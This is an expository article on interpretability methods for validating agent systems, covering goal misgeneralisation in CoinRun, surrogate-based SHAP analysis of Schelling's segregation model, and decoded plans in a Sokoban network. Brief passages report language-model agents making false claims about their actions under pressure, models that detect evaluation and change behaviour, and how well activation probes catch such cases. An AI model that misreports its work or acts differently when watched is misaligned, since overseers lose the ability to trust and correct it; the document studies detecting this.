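# Using interpretability tools to find hidden parameters, roles and dynamics when validating agent systems

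## Agents, hidden variables and the tools that read them

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning system arrives at its outputs. Much of the work has dealt with single predictions, for instance by identifying which pixels led a classifier to label a photograph a dog. Researchers now also apply it to agents, programs that act over many steps, during validation. This is when engineers check that a system does what they intended, and for the reasons they intended.

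Validation usually means running a system on new inputs and scoring its outputs. This is fast, takes few resources, and is enough for many purposes. But two models can behave identically on every test input while computing their answers differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of one model that relies on features that will hold up elsewhere and another that relies on a brittle shortcut. The difference between them is a hidden variable, a quantity that shapes what a system does but that nobody can read from its outputs.

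### Agents and what they hide

An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. Examples include a household in a simulated city, a network that plays a video game and a language model that books flights. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In a simulation the policy may be two lines of code, while in a game-playing network it is spread over millions of numbers, which reinforcement learning has adjusted to make actions that lead to reward more likely. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents as systems in which the model does the reasoning and the software around it supplies memory, tools and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model.

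In a multi-agent system, several agents share one environment. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) denotes agent i's observation by oᵢ, any messages it receives from other agents by cᵢ, and its action by aᵢ. During training, a learning algorithm also sends the agent a correction, ∇ᵢ. An engineer can log all of these and still not know which agent the result depended on.

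The hidden variables in such systems fall into parameters, roles and dynamics.

Parameters stay fixed while the system runs. Some are settings chosen by a modeller, such as how many similar neighbours a simulated household needs in order to stay where it is. Others are dispositions that agents acquired in training, sometimes without anyone intending it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. Nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices, yet when they fitted one score per object to part of the data, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents that had gone through two rounds of training with different goals also kept some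 preference for features of the earlier goal.

An agent's role, such as leader, worker or secret collaborator, is defined by its relation to the other agents in the group. Inspecting one agent alone may therefore not reveal its role.

Dynamics, such as a plan, a belief about an opponent or an error moving through a workflow, change from step to step. Zhu and colleagues sketch a case in which a mistake in perception at step t narrows the reasoning at t+2, skews the choice of tool at t+4 and becomes a visible failure only at t+7. An explanation of step t+7 alone would miss the cause. The three kinds overlap (a belief that never updates is in practice a parameter), but the distinction matters for method because a single reading can capture a parameter but will usually miss a plan.

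### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of why outputs are not enough comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, with no other rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a large variety of computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

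The agent learned to reach the coin reliably on levels where "fetch the coin" and "go right" require the same moves and earn the same reward. Even if a tester generated a million new levels the same way, the scores for the two goals would match on every one.

Then the researchers moved the coin. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call the goal the designers rewarded the intended objective, and the goal the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which the two objectives differ in a new setting but the agent still acts capably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication.

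Even with the coin moved, a score can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The coin is often in the path of an agent moving right, so the score alone doesn't show that the agent was seeking it.

Moving the coin also doesn't establish that the agent's goal was "go right", because the agent might have been heading for the tall wall that the coin had always been next to. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, still moving right. So behaviour can separate rival hypotheses, provided that someone has thought of them and can build the test.

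The same experiment also found a flaw in the critic, a second component used in training to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Watching the agent play would not have exposed it. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two wrong goals, "go right" in the component that acts and "be at the wall" in the component that evaluates.

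Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but this remedy requires knowing which feature of the world to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" when the true goal and its stand-in diverge, and acknowledges that its training method may need other assumptions if no such level is available before deployment. A language model that detects when it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour creates a similar problem, because tests then don't show how it behaves outside them. Interpretability is most useful in these cases, whether engineers analyse an opaque network after training or build the policy from readable parts, like the decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), whose rules exposed a wrongly learned goal.

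### Tools for reading and changing a network

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. One version computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory and averages the effect of adding an input to each possible combination of the other inputs. Langosco and colleagues drew gradient maps for the critic in the coin experiment, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. This fits the other evidence but would have been weak evidence on its own, because attribution identifies influential inputs without showing what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues add that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters.

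Attribution methods designed for inputs also work poorly on the components of an agent. SHAP requires evaluating 2ⁿ combinations of n components, and Zhu and colleagues point out that most of these are meaningless in a pipeline because, for example, a planner can't work without the perception module's output.

The remaining tools are white-box, meaning that they need access to the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a hidden variable from those numbers. In the form that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, use, it is

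ŷ = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations at one layer, rescaled to a common range of variation. The weights w and the offset b are fitted to labelled examples, such as activations recorded with and without an error in the input, while the network itself stays frozen. The sigmoid function σ converts the weighted sum into an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the variable is present.

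Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the precautions. One is to retrain the same probe on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its score on the real labels and its score on the random ones. Another precaution is to train a probe on the raw input, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If a probe trained only on the board does as well as one trained on the activations, we learn little about the network from the result.

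A probe finds only what researchers have chosen to look for. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn features without labels. They rebuild each activation pattern from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features that match particular strategies in an agent that must infer a hidden rule for sorting shapes into buckets. However, Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may have no causal effect on a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, which were used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, go further by translating activations into sentences.

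All of these tools observe the agent, whereas an intervention deliberately changes an internal value to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example, using another agent from the experiments of Langosco and colleagues that produced the coin agent. In training, this agent had always found its reward, a piece of cheese, near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

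The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 numbers. The researchers identified by eye eleven channels whose activations marked the position of the cheese. They then used patching, which meant running the network on a second maze, copying the activations of those eleven channels, and pasting them into the run on the original maze. If the channels carry the position of the cheese, patching should alter the agent's behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, but not when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the most probable action at the point where the routes divide in 40% of cases with the cheese elsewhere and in 11% with the cheese in the same place. The changes in the second group suggest that the channels also carry a little information besides the position of the cheese.

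Steering sets an activation directly to the desired value, without using a second maze. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation to +5.5, the agent often, but not always, walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any edit did, so the network presumably has other components that track the cheese, which they had not found.

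### Scoring a detector

The literature reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for most probes. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random case where the hidden variable is present than to a random case where it is absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A deployed monitor, however, needs a specific threshold for raising an alarm, while AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no operator would tolerate. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is more practical. It measures the share of real cases the monitor catches when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of benign cases trigger an alarm. A low false-alarm rate matters because the behaviour being monitored is usually rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for at most 10 true ones.

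A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under various kinds of pressure. A language-model judge then compared the agents' reports with records of their actions. A probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained such claims. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37.

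Even these figures slightly overstate its performance, because the false-alarm rate is per turn and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would cause at least one false alarm in roughly 15% of innocent runs of that length. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts that Google's Gemini had produced. Reading a second model's activations may therefore be useful for monitoring, but it provides no evidence about the internals of the agent that made the claim.

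### Presence, use and added value

Three questions apply to every case: whether the variable is present in the system's internals, whether the system uses it, and whether reading it provides information that watching the system's behaviour does not.

A well-controlled probe can show only whether information is present in a network's activations. Researchers train the network on its own task, freeze it, and then train the probe separately on the activations. Belinkov objects that this second step no longer involves the network's task. The probe would score the same whether the later layers used the information or discarded it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks can encode a property incidentally. Belinkov describes the test, in which a model is trained on data where the property never varies and so cannot help with the task. A probe may still learn to predict the property.

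Whether a model uses the information a probe finds has to be established case by case, because experiments that remove or alter that information have had mixed results. In one that Belinkov reviews, researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and found that a high probe score did not necessarily mean a large drop in performance. In another, using a probe to adjust the activations improved a model's subject-verb agreement on test sentences.

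Goel and colleagues gave language models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier answer had been silently replaced with a wrong one. Linear probes detected the corruption with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. Detecting the corruption was therefore not a reliable way to forecast failure in these tests. The models may still have used the signal, since a signal equally strong in every corrupted case could not distinguish the cases that ended in a wrong answer from those that ended in a correct one.

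Probes need examples that distinguish between possible variables as much as behavioural tests do. Suppose someone trains a probe for the coin's position on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The labels would fit the position of the end wall just as well, so even a perfect score would not show which of the two the probe had found.

Showing that an internal reading adds value requires comparing it with the simplest external signal at the same false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) makes this comparison for monitors that look for harmful requests in a model's activations. Across 15 models, activations read just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the model's own refusals. But the gain followed the model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from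 refusals in unusual wording that the automatic count had missed. Such a monitor is weakest on the harmful requests a model readily answers, which are the ones it is meant to catch. Activations read earlier, at the end of the user's request, were largely independent of the decision to refuse, but probes there did only about as well as text-only classifiers.

Other comparisons favour using the model's internals. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studied monitors for language-model agents. On one test set, adding activations to the observable signals raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points at a false-alarm limit of 5%. At a limit of 10%, the gain was about 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught 64% of cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit, short of the 80% requirement the study had set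 in advance for both.

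## The parameters that drive Schelling's segregation model

Unlike the coin-seeking agent, which acted on a rule that nobody had written down, the agents in Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation follow an explicit rule that fits in a sentence. The influence of each of the rule's parameters on the result is still hidden.

The model scatters agents of two or more types over a grid and leaves some cells empty. An agent moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own type. As *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) notes, the model is famous because even a modest preference for similar neighbours can separate the groups across the whole grid.

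*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an agent is content if the share of its neighbours of another type is below a threshold. At each step every discontented agent moves to a random empty cell, and the run ends when all agents are content. The paper calls this threshold an "intolerance threshold", but raising it makes an agent more tolerant, so "tolerance threshold" is clearer.

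The outcome is hard to predict because each move changes other agents' neighbourhoods. An agent that leaves gives nearby agents of its type one fewer similar neighbour, and it may be unwelcome where it arrives, so some of the agents in both places then move too. In one example, three types filled 60% of a 30 by 30 grid, with a threshold of 33%. If the groups were equal in size, about two-thirds of an agent's neighbours would be unlike it under random placement. Movement stopped after 15 steps, when the average was 30%. A modeller can't tell from the rule alone how long agents will keep moving, or whether they would still settle on a more crowded grid.

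### Building a surrogate

The usual remedy is sensitivity analysis, varying the parameters and measuring how the output changes. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (Garrone, 2025) lists two common forms. Morris screening changes one parameter at a time from many starting points, and Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the parameters and their interactions. Both need many runs, and a single run of the Schelling simulation took between 3 seconds and 30 minutes. Saves and colleagues therefore trained surrogate models, which are fast statistical models that imitate the simulator, and analysed those instead.

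The study varied five parameters: the tolerance threshold (0 to 1), the density of agents (0.01 to 1), the distance over which agents count neighbours (1 to 10), the number of types (2 to 5) and the length of the grid's edge (10 to 40). It used a Latin hypercube, which spreads samples evenly over each parameter's range, to choose 200 settings. It ran each setting five times because starting positions and moves are random. The 1,000 runs took about a day and a half.

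They recorded two outputs. One was convergence, meaning whether movement stopped within 1,000 steps. The other was sparsity, which for one agent is

(unlike neighbours + empty cells) / similar neighbours,

averaged over all agents. Each agent counts as its own neighbour, so the denominator is never zero. Low sparsity indicates segregation. In total 546 runs converged and 454 did not. In 16 of the 200 settings the answer depended on the random seed.

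Saves and colleagues then trained 16 kinds of surrogate on 50 of the settings and tested them on the other 150. The table shows results for seven of them. Sparsity error is the root-mean-square error, and the convergence score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The last column compares the actual squared errors on sparsity with the variance the surrogate predicted, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means they match.

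| Surrogate | Sparsity error | Convergence score | Uncertainty mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a pretrained network for tables) | 4.31 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 6.35 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 6.86 | 0.83 | 4.13 |
| Gaussian process (a smooth fit with error bars) | 8.22 | 0.87 | 3.14 |
| Linear regression | 8.56 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees) | 9.21 | 0.82 | 3.44 |
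| Nearest neighbours (an average of similar settings) | 11.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Several surrogates predicted convergence well, but sparsity was much harder to predict. Even the best surrogate's typical error on sparsity was more than half the average value, which was about 7.6 over all 1,000 runs. Some of that error is unavoidable noise, since repeated runs of the same setting also differed. The Gaussian process was also overconfident. Its squared errors averaged about 23 times the variance it predicted, assuming the logarithm is natural.

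### Dividing an effect between parameters

With a surrogate in hand, a modeller can ask how much each parameter contributed to a particular prediction. Parameters interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based and which can also divide a team's score among its members, handles this by averaging over every order in which the changes could happen. For parameter i out of a set N of n parameters, it is

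φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the output when only the parameters in S have changed, and |S| is the number of parameters in S. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Take an invented example with two parameters and a segregation index. The index is 0.50 at baseline, 0.80 if only tolerance changes, 0.55 if only density changes and 0.90 if both change. There are two orderings, so each has a weight of one half:

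- Tolerance: ½ (0.80 − 0.50) + ½ (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.325
- Density: ½ (0.55 − 0.50) + ½ (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.075

The shares add up to 0.40, the whole change from 0.50 to 0.90. Made separately, the two changes would have added 0.30 and 0.05. The remaining 0.05 appears only when both occur, and the Shapley value splits it equally. The final shares alone don't show this interaction, so Saves and colleagues also define interaction values that measure it separately.

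SHAP applies the same formula to a model's prediction. When it leaves a parameter out, it averages the predictions over a background set of values for that parameter. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. They depend on the background set, so analysts need to report it. Averaging the size of each parameter's shares over many settings turns these local explanations into a global ranking of the parameters.

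### Which parameters mattered

In the random forest, the tolerance threshold had the most influence on convergence, and density had the most influence on sparsity. Grid size had little effect on either. The decision tree and the gradient-boosted trees both first split the data by whether the threshold was below 0.63. Saves and colleagues retrained the surrogates 100 times on random selections of 126 settings to put error bars on the rankings, keeping the five runs of each setting together.

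The effect of density on sparsity is partly built into the measure. If all eight cells around an agent are empty, its sparsity is 8/1 = 8. If four hold similar neighbours and four hold unlike ones, it is 4/5 = 0.8. A nearly empty grid therefore gets a very high score however its few agents are arranged, and the SHAP values did show sparsity rising sharply at low density. The ranking is correct for sparsity, but it doesn't show that density is the main cause of segregation.

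The interactions between parameters are more informative than each parameter's average effect. The threshold raised or lowered sparsity depending on how far agents could see and whether the run converged, so a curve of its average effect would misrepresent both cases. The tipping point for convergence also depended on density.

Saves and colleagues located the tipping point by mapping uncertainty. They used disagreement among the trees of a random forest to estimate what the surrogate had failed to learn. They then trained a second forest on the size of the first one's errors to estimate the simulator's randomness, and combined the two estimates as σ_total = √(σ_random² + σ_surrogate²). This separates the two sources only approximately, because the first forest's errors also include its failures to fit. But the total uncertainty peaked where small changes in the threshold switched the outcome,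 so validators should do extra runs at those settings.

### Using the shares to check a simulation

Shapley shares can identify parameters that have almost no effect, which a modeller may then hold constant or remove. In the same paper's second case, a hybrid-electric aircraft design, four of the twelve variables accounted for less than 1% of the explained importance. Grigoryan and Collins (2023), in *Feature Importance for Uncertainty Quantification in Agent-Based Modeling*, recommend using the method to simplify agent-based models this way.

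Their own data show that a parameter can have no effect under the sampled conditions and matter a great deal elsewhere, so a modeller should be careful about removing any. They analysed ten laboratory experiments on rotifers, microscopic animals that eat algae, and ranked the variables that predicted the number of rotifers. External disturbance had an importance of zero in every experiment but one, where it ranked third.

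The shares could also expose coding errors. If a program read the viewing distance from a settings file but never passed it to the function that counts neighbours, the viewing distance would have a share close to zero for every output. An effect in the wrong direction would also suggest a bug. This use is plausible, but Saves and colleagues don't report finding a bug this way. A near-zero share might also mean that the surrogate missed a real effect. Running the simulator itself at both ends of the parameter's range would quickly show whether it had.

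### When the explanation misleads

The most serious problem is that the shares describe the surrogate. Linear regression and gradient boosting both scored 0.82 on convergence, but they fell into different groups when Saves and colleagues grouped the 16 surrogates by their SHAP rankings. One group, which included the random forest and the Gaussian process, emphasised the effect of the threshold on convergence and of density on sparsity. The other gave more weight to local effects, such as that of grid size on sparsity. A decision to drop grid size from the model would therefore depend on the choice of surrogate. Saves and colleagues conclude that most of their explanations reveal more about the surrogates than about Schelling's model.

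They also offer a partial defence, arguing that very different kinds of model are unlikely to share the same artefact. Surrogates that made similar predictions tended to give similar explanations, with a correlation of around 0.85. Checking for agreement is a reasonable filter, but all the surrogates learned from the same runs, and their agreement doesn't test the explanations against the simulator.

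Saves and colleagues consider it impractical to compute SHAP values directly on a slow simulator, but a smaller check looks feasible. Explaining the change from one setting to another, as in the worked example, takes 2⁵ = 32 combinations for five parameters. Running each combination five times makes 160 simulations, which would take about six hours at the average pace of the original thousand.

Correlated inputs cause a different kind of distortion. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists them among the conditions that explanation methods handle badly. If two parameters always rise together, the data can't show which one matters, and a method that varies them separately has to run the surrogate on combinations that weren't in its training data. The Schelling study avoided this by sampling its parameters independently,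 which is rarely possible with observational data. In most of the rotifer experiments, the best predictors were the number of eggs and the egg ratio. But the egg ratio is the number of eggs divided by the number of animals, so dividing the number of eggs by the egg ratio gives the number of animals, which is what the model was supposed to predict. The algae that the rotifers eat ranked near the bottom, but this is very weak evidence about the algae's role in the ecosystem.

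### Can the parameters be recovered?

Validators often need to infer parameters from observed behaviour, but different settings may produce the same output. A parameter is identifiable if its true value can be distinguished from the alternatives using the data. *Solving Stochastic Inverse Problems in Embedding Space* (2025), which uses Schelling's model as a test case, observes that the model's patterns differ in their details but share the same large-scale structure. Similar final maps are therefore weak evidence that two simulations had the same settings.

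Parameter recovery directly tests whether an estimation method can find the parameters that generated a dataset. A researcher picks parameter values, simulates data with them, gives the method only the data and compares its estimates with the original values. The same logic applies when researchers plant a hidden objective in a language model to see whether an auditor can find it.

Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, ran such tests on models of human decisions in two laboratory tasks. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two buttons with unknown chances of reward. The simulated learner updates its estimate ŝ of one button's chance of paying out by

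ŝ_new = ŝ_old + λ (r − ŝ_old),

where r is the latest outcome, recoded according to which button the learner pressed, and λ is the learning rate. A second parameter, τ, is the probability that the learner presses the button it did not intend to. At τ = 0.5 its actions are random.

For each combination of values, they simulated 60 participants making 300 choices each. They recovered τ well, but recovered λ only when it lay between about 0.1 and 0.3 and τ was below 0.4. When the true learning rate was above 0.5, the estimates barely changed with it and depended mostly on the noise. When τ was above 0.4, random button-pressing ranked as the better explanation in the model comparison, even though a learner had produced the data.

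The learning-rate model best described 16 of the 60 human participants. Their estimated learning rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, with a small cluster at the high end. The recovery test shows that the high estimates deserve little trust, even though the fitting procedure returned them as readily as the others.

The other task, judging which of two striped patches had more contrast, showed that different parameters can produce similar choices. Very noisy perception led to choices like those of someone who sees well but often presses the wrong button, and the parameter estimates only partly distinguished the two.

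The equivalent test for Schelling's model would be to run it at known settings and try to infer them from the output. One sparsity value and a yes-or-no result for convergence are very unlikely to be enough to determine five parameters. Complete maps, or records of which agents moved and when, would provide more information for estimating them.

### When the simulated agents are language models

Researchers have begun replacing the threshold rule with a language model that decides whether to move. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation of Chicago that uses 2010 census data to condense 2,654,858 residents into 19,235 weighted agents. Each decision comes with a satisfaction score and a written reason. Using a language model lets households weigh schools, safety and cost, which Schelling's rule ignores, but it also makes the identifiability problem worse. As *SocioVerse2* acknowledges,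 very different individual reasoning can lead to the same segregation index, so matching Chicago's real index would not show that the simulated households moved for realistic reasons. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), which uses a variant of Schelling's model, lists a comparison with human participants as future work.

Settings are also harder to sample when a language model makes the decisions. A Latin hypercube can cover the range of a threshold, but the wording of a prompt has no obvious range, and each run costs far more. *Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) simulated about 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony in a stadium and compared the results with video. The paper tested 512 settings of a conventional model, with three runs each. When a language model, GPT-6 Luna, made the decisions, the paper tested 16 settings, with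 one run each, and kept the prompts fixed.

In the conventional model, everyone walked to the nearest exit. Its error on the direction of movement was between 1.15 and 1.47 in all 512 settings, on a scale where 1 means moving perpendicular to the real crowd. When no parameter makes much difference to an error, the rules are probably at fault, and further tuning won't help.

Letting the language model choose destinations improved the direction of movement in 15 of the 16 matched settings, but it worsened the match to the number of people present over time, also in 15 of the 16. The conventional model had matched that number partly by accident, because jams at the nearest exits kept people in the area. Once the agents spread out over more exits, the jams eased and the area emptied even faster. Real attendees had stayed to meet their families and take photographs, but the language-model agents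 had no action for gathering somewhere before leaving. Adding one reduced this error in all 16 settings. The behaviour was therefore missing because the agents lacked the option, which someone studying only the language model would have overlooked.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the company behind the language model may change it. A surrogate trained on earlier runs could then give a confident but outdated explanation of the simulation.

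## A plan found inside a Sokoban-playing network

A modeller can use a surrogate to study a simulator from outside, but a neural network that has learned a game by trial and error has no named parameters to vary, and its behaviour may depend on something that changes from move to move, such as a plan. Much of the work on finding a plan inside a network uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a small walled grid and must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

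### Good play without a model of the game

Programs that plan usually contain a model that predicts what each move will do and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves in that model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built an agent with neither, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), and trained it on Sokoban levels using only rewards.

The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and activations carry over from one tick to the next and from one move to the next. The layers are convolutional, meaning they compute a square's new values mainly from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer's activations therefore form a grid that matches the board, with 32 channels, or numbers per square.

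After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 96% for a large conventional network. Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information. Its success on a harder set of levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network showed no comparable gain.

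They called this approach behaviourist because they judged planning by its effects: coping with new levels, learning from little data and using extra time. This did not establish whether the network worked out future moves or had learned a very large stock of reactions that happened to suit the levels.

### Reading a plan square by square

To settle this, Bush, Chung and colleagues first defined planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They trained their own DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and looked for each of these three abilities in turn.

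The researchers first guessed that the network might represent a plan by encoding two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the level had ended.

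For each value k, their probe computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g holds the 32 activations at one square in one layer and wₖ holds 32 learned weights. The highest score wins. With five values, the whole probe has only 160 weights. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the contents of the board.

The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The table gives the F1 score for the network's second layer, averaged over the five values. It also includes probes whose input covered a 3 by 3 patch of squares.

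| What the probe predicts | One square, activations | One square, board only | 3 by 3 patch, activations | 3 by 3 patch, board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the agent's next entry | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Direction of the next box push | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The board-only baseline is weak because the contents of one square reveal little about a route. Yet probes can predict where a box will go next from the activations at a single square, even though this depends on walls, boxes and targets elsewhere. Giving these probes the neighbouring squares' activations as well barely helped, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

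The same method also showed that the plan is more like a set of directions marked across the board than a list of moves. If it were a list, a probe should be able to read off the action the network will take in one step, two steps and so on. Bush and colleagues trained probes on an entire layer, with 64 times as many weights, to predict each of the next ten actions. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

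### How the plan forms

Decoding the map after each tick shows how the network builds it. Arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they join, often for several boxes at once. Computer scientists call this general strategy bidirectional search. Most search programs extend one path at a time, but this network can extend many at once because a convolutional layer updates every square together.

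The map also changes when a route won't work. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often.

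Two larger tests support the same interpretation. In 1,000 levels, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. They also designed levels with one box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The obvious first push puts the near box on its target but permanently blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra steps to solve at least half, which is what we would expect if the plan has to grow back from the far end before it affects the first move.

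The agent was less consistent when the board changed during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows moved to another route, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the plan sometimes stayed the same, as in two of the paper's five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

### Writing in a different plan

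To test whether the network uses the decoded map, the researchers changed it. For a chosen square they replaced the activations g with

g′ = g + wₖ,

which raises the probe's score for value k by the squared length of wₖ. If the network reads its plan from the same directions in its activations, its behaviour should change too.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added a vector for "never" to the network's activations at the squares of the short route, and a vector for a single direction at the start of the long route. The network had to work out the rest of the long route itself, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by that route.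 As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar magnitude.

| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did better than one might expect. For the agent's path, their success rate varied from one random set to another, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Almost any disturbance to the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent along the only other route. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it. Decoded plans from the altered runs also showed arrows along the whole long route, well beyond the square where the researchers had written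 one.

Bush and colleagues then compared copies of the agent saved after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Copies whose activations gave better probe scores also tended to gain more from five steps of thinking time on 1,000 harder levels. This links the decoded plan to the behaviour that had first suggested planning. The link is only a correlation, though, and many abilities improve together early in training.

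Results on harder levels were more mixed. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC(3,3) and tried to redirect it at about 24,000 points in difficult levels. Their edit was more precise. It raised the score for the chosen direction only to a set value and reset the scores for the other directions to zero. Changing the box map redirected the box 49.3% of the time, and changing the agent map redirected the agent 7.1% of the time. Many of these edits pushed the network towards moves that would have ruined the level. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end raised the figures to 82.5% for the box and 20.7% for the agent.

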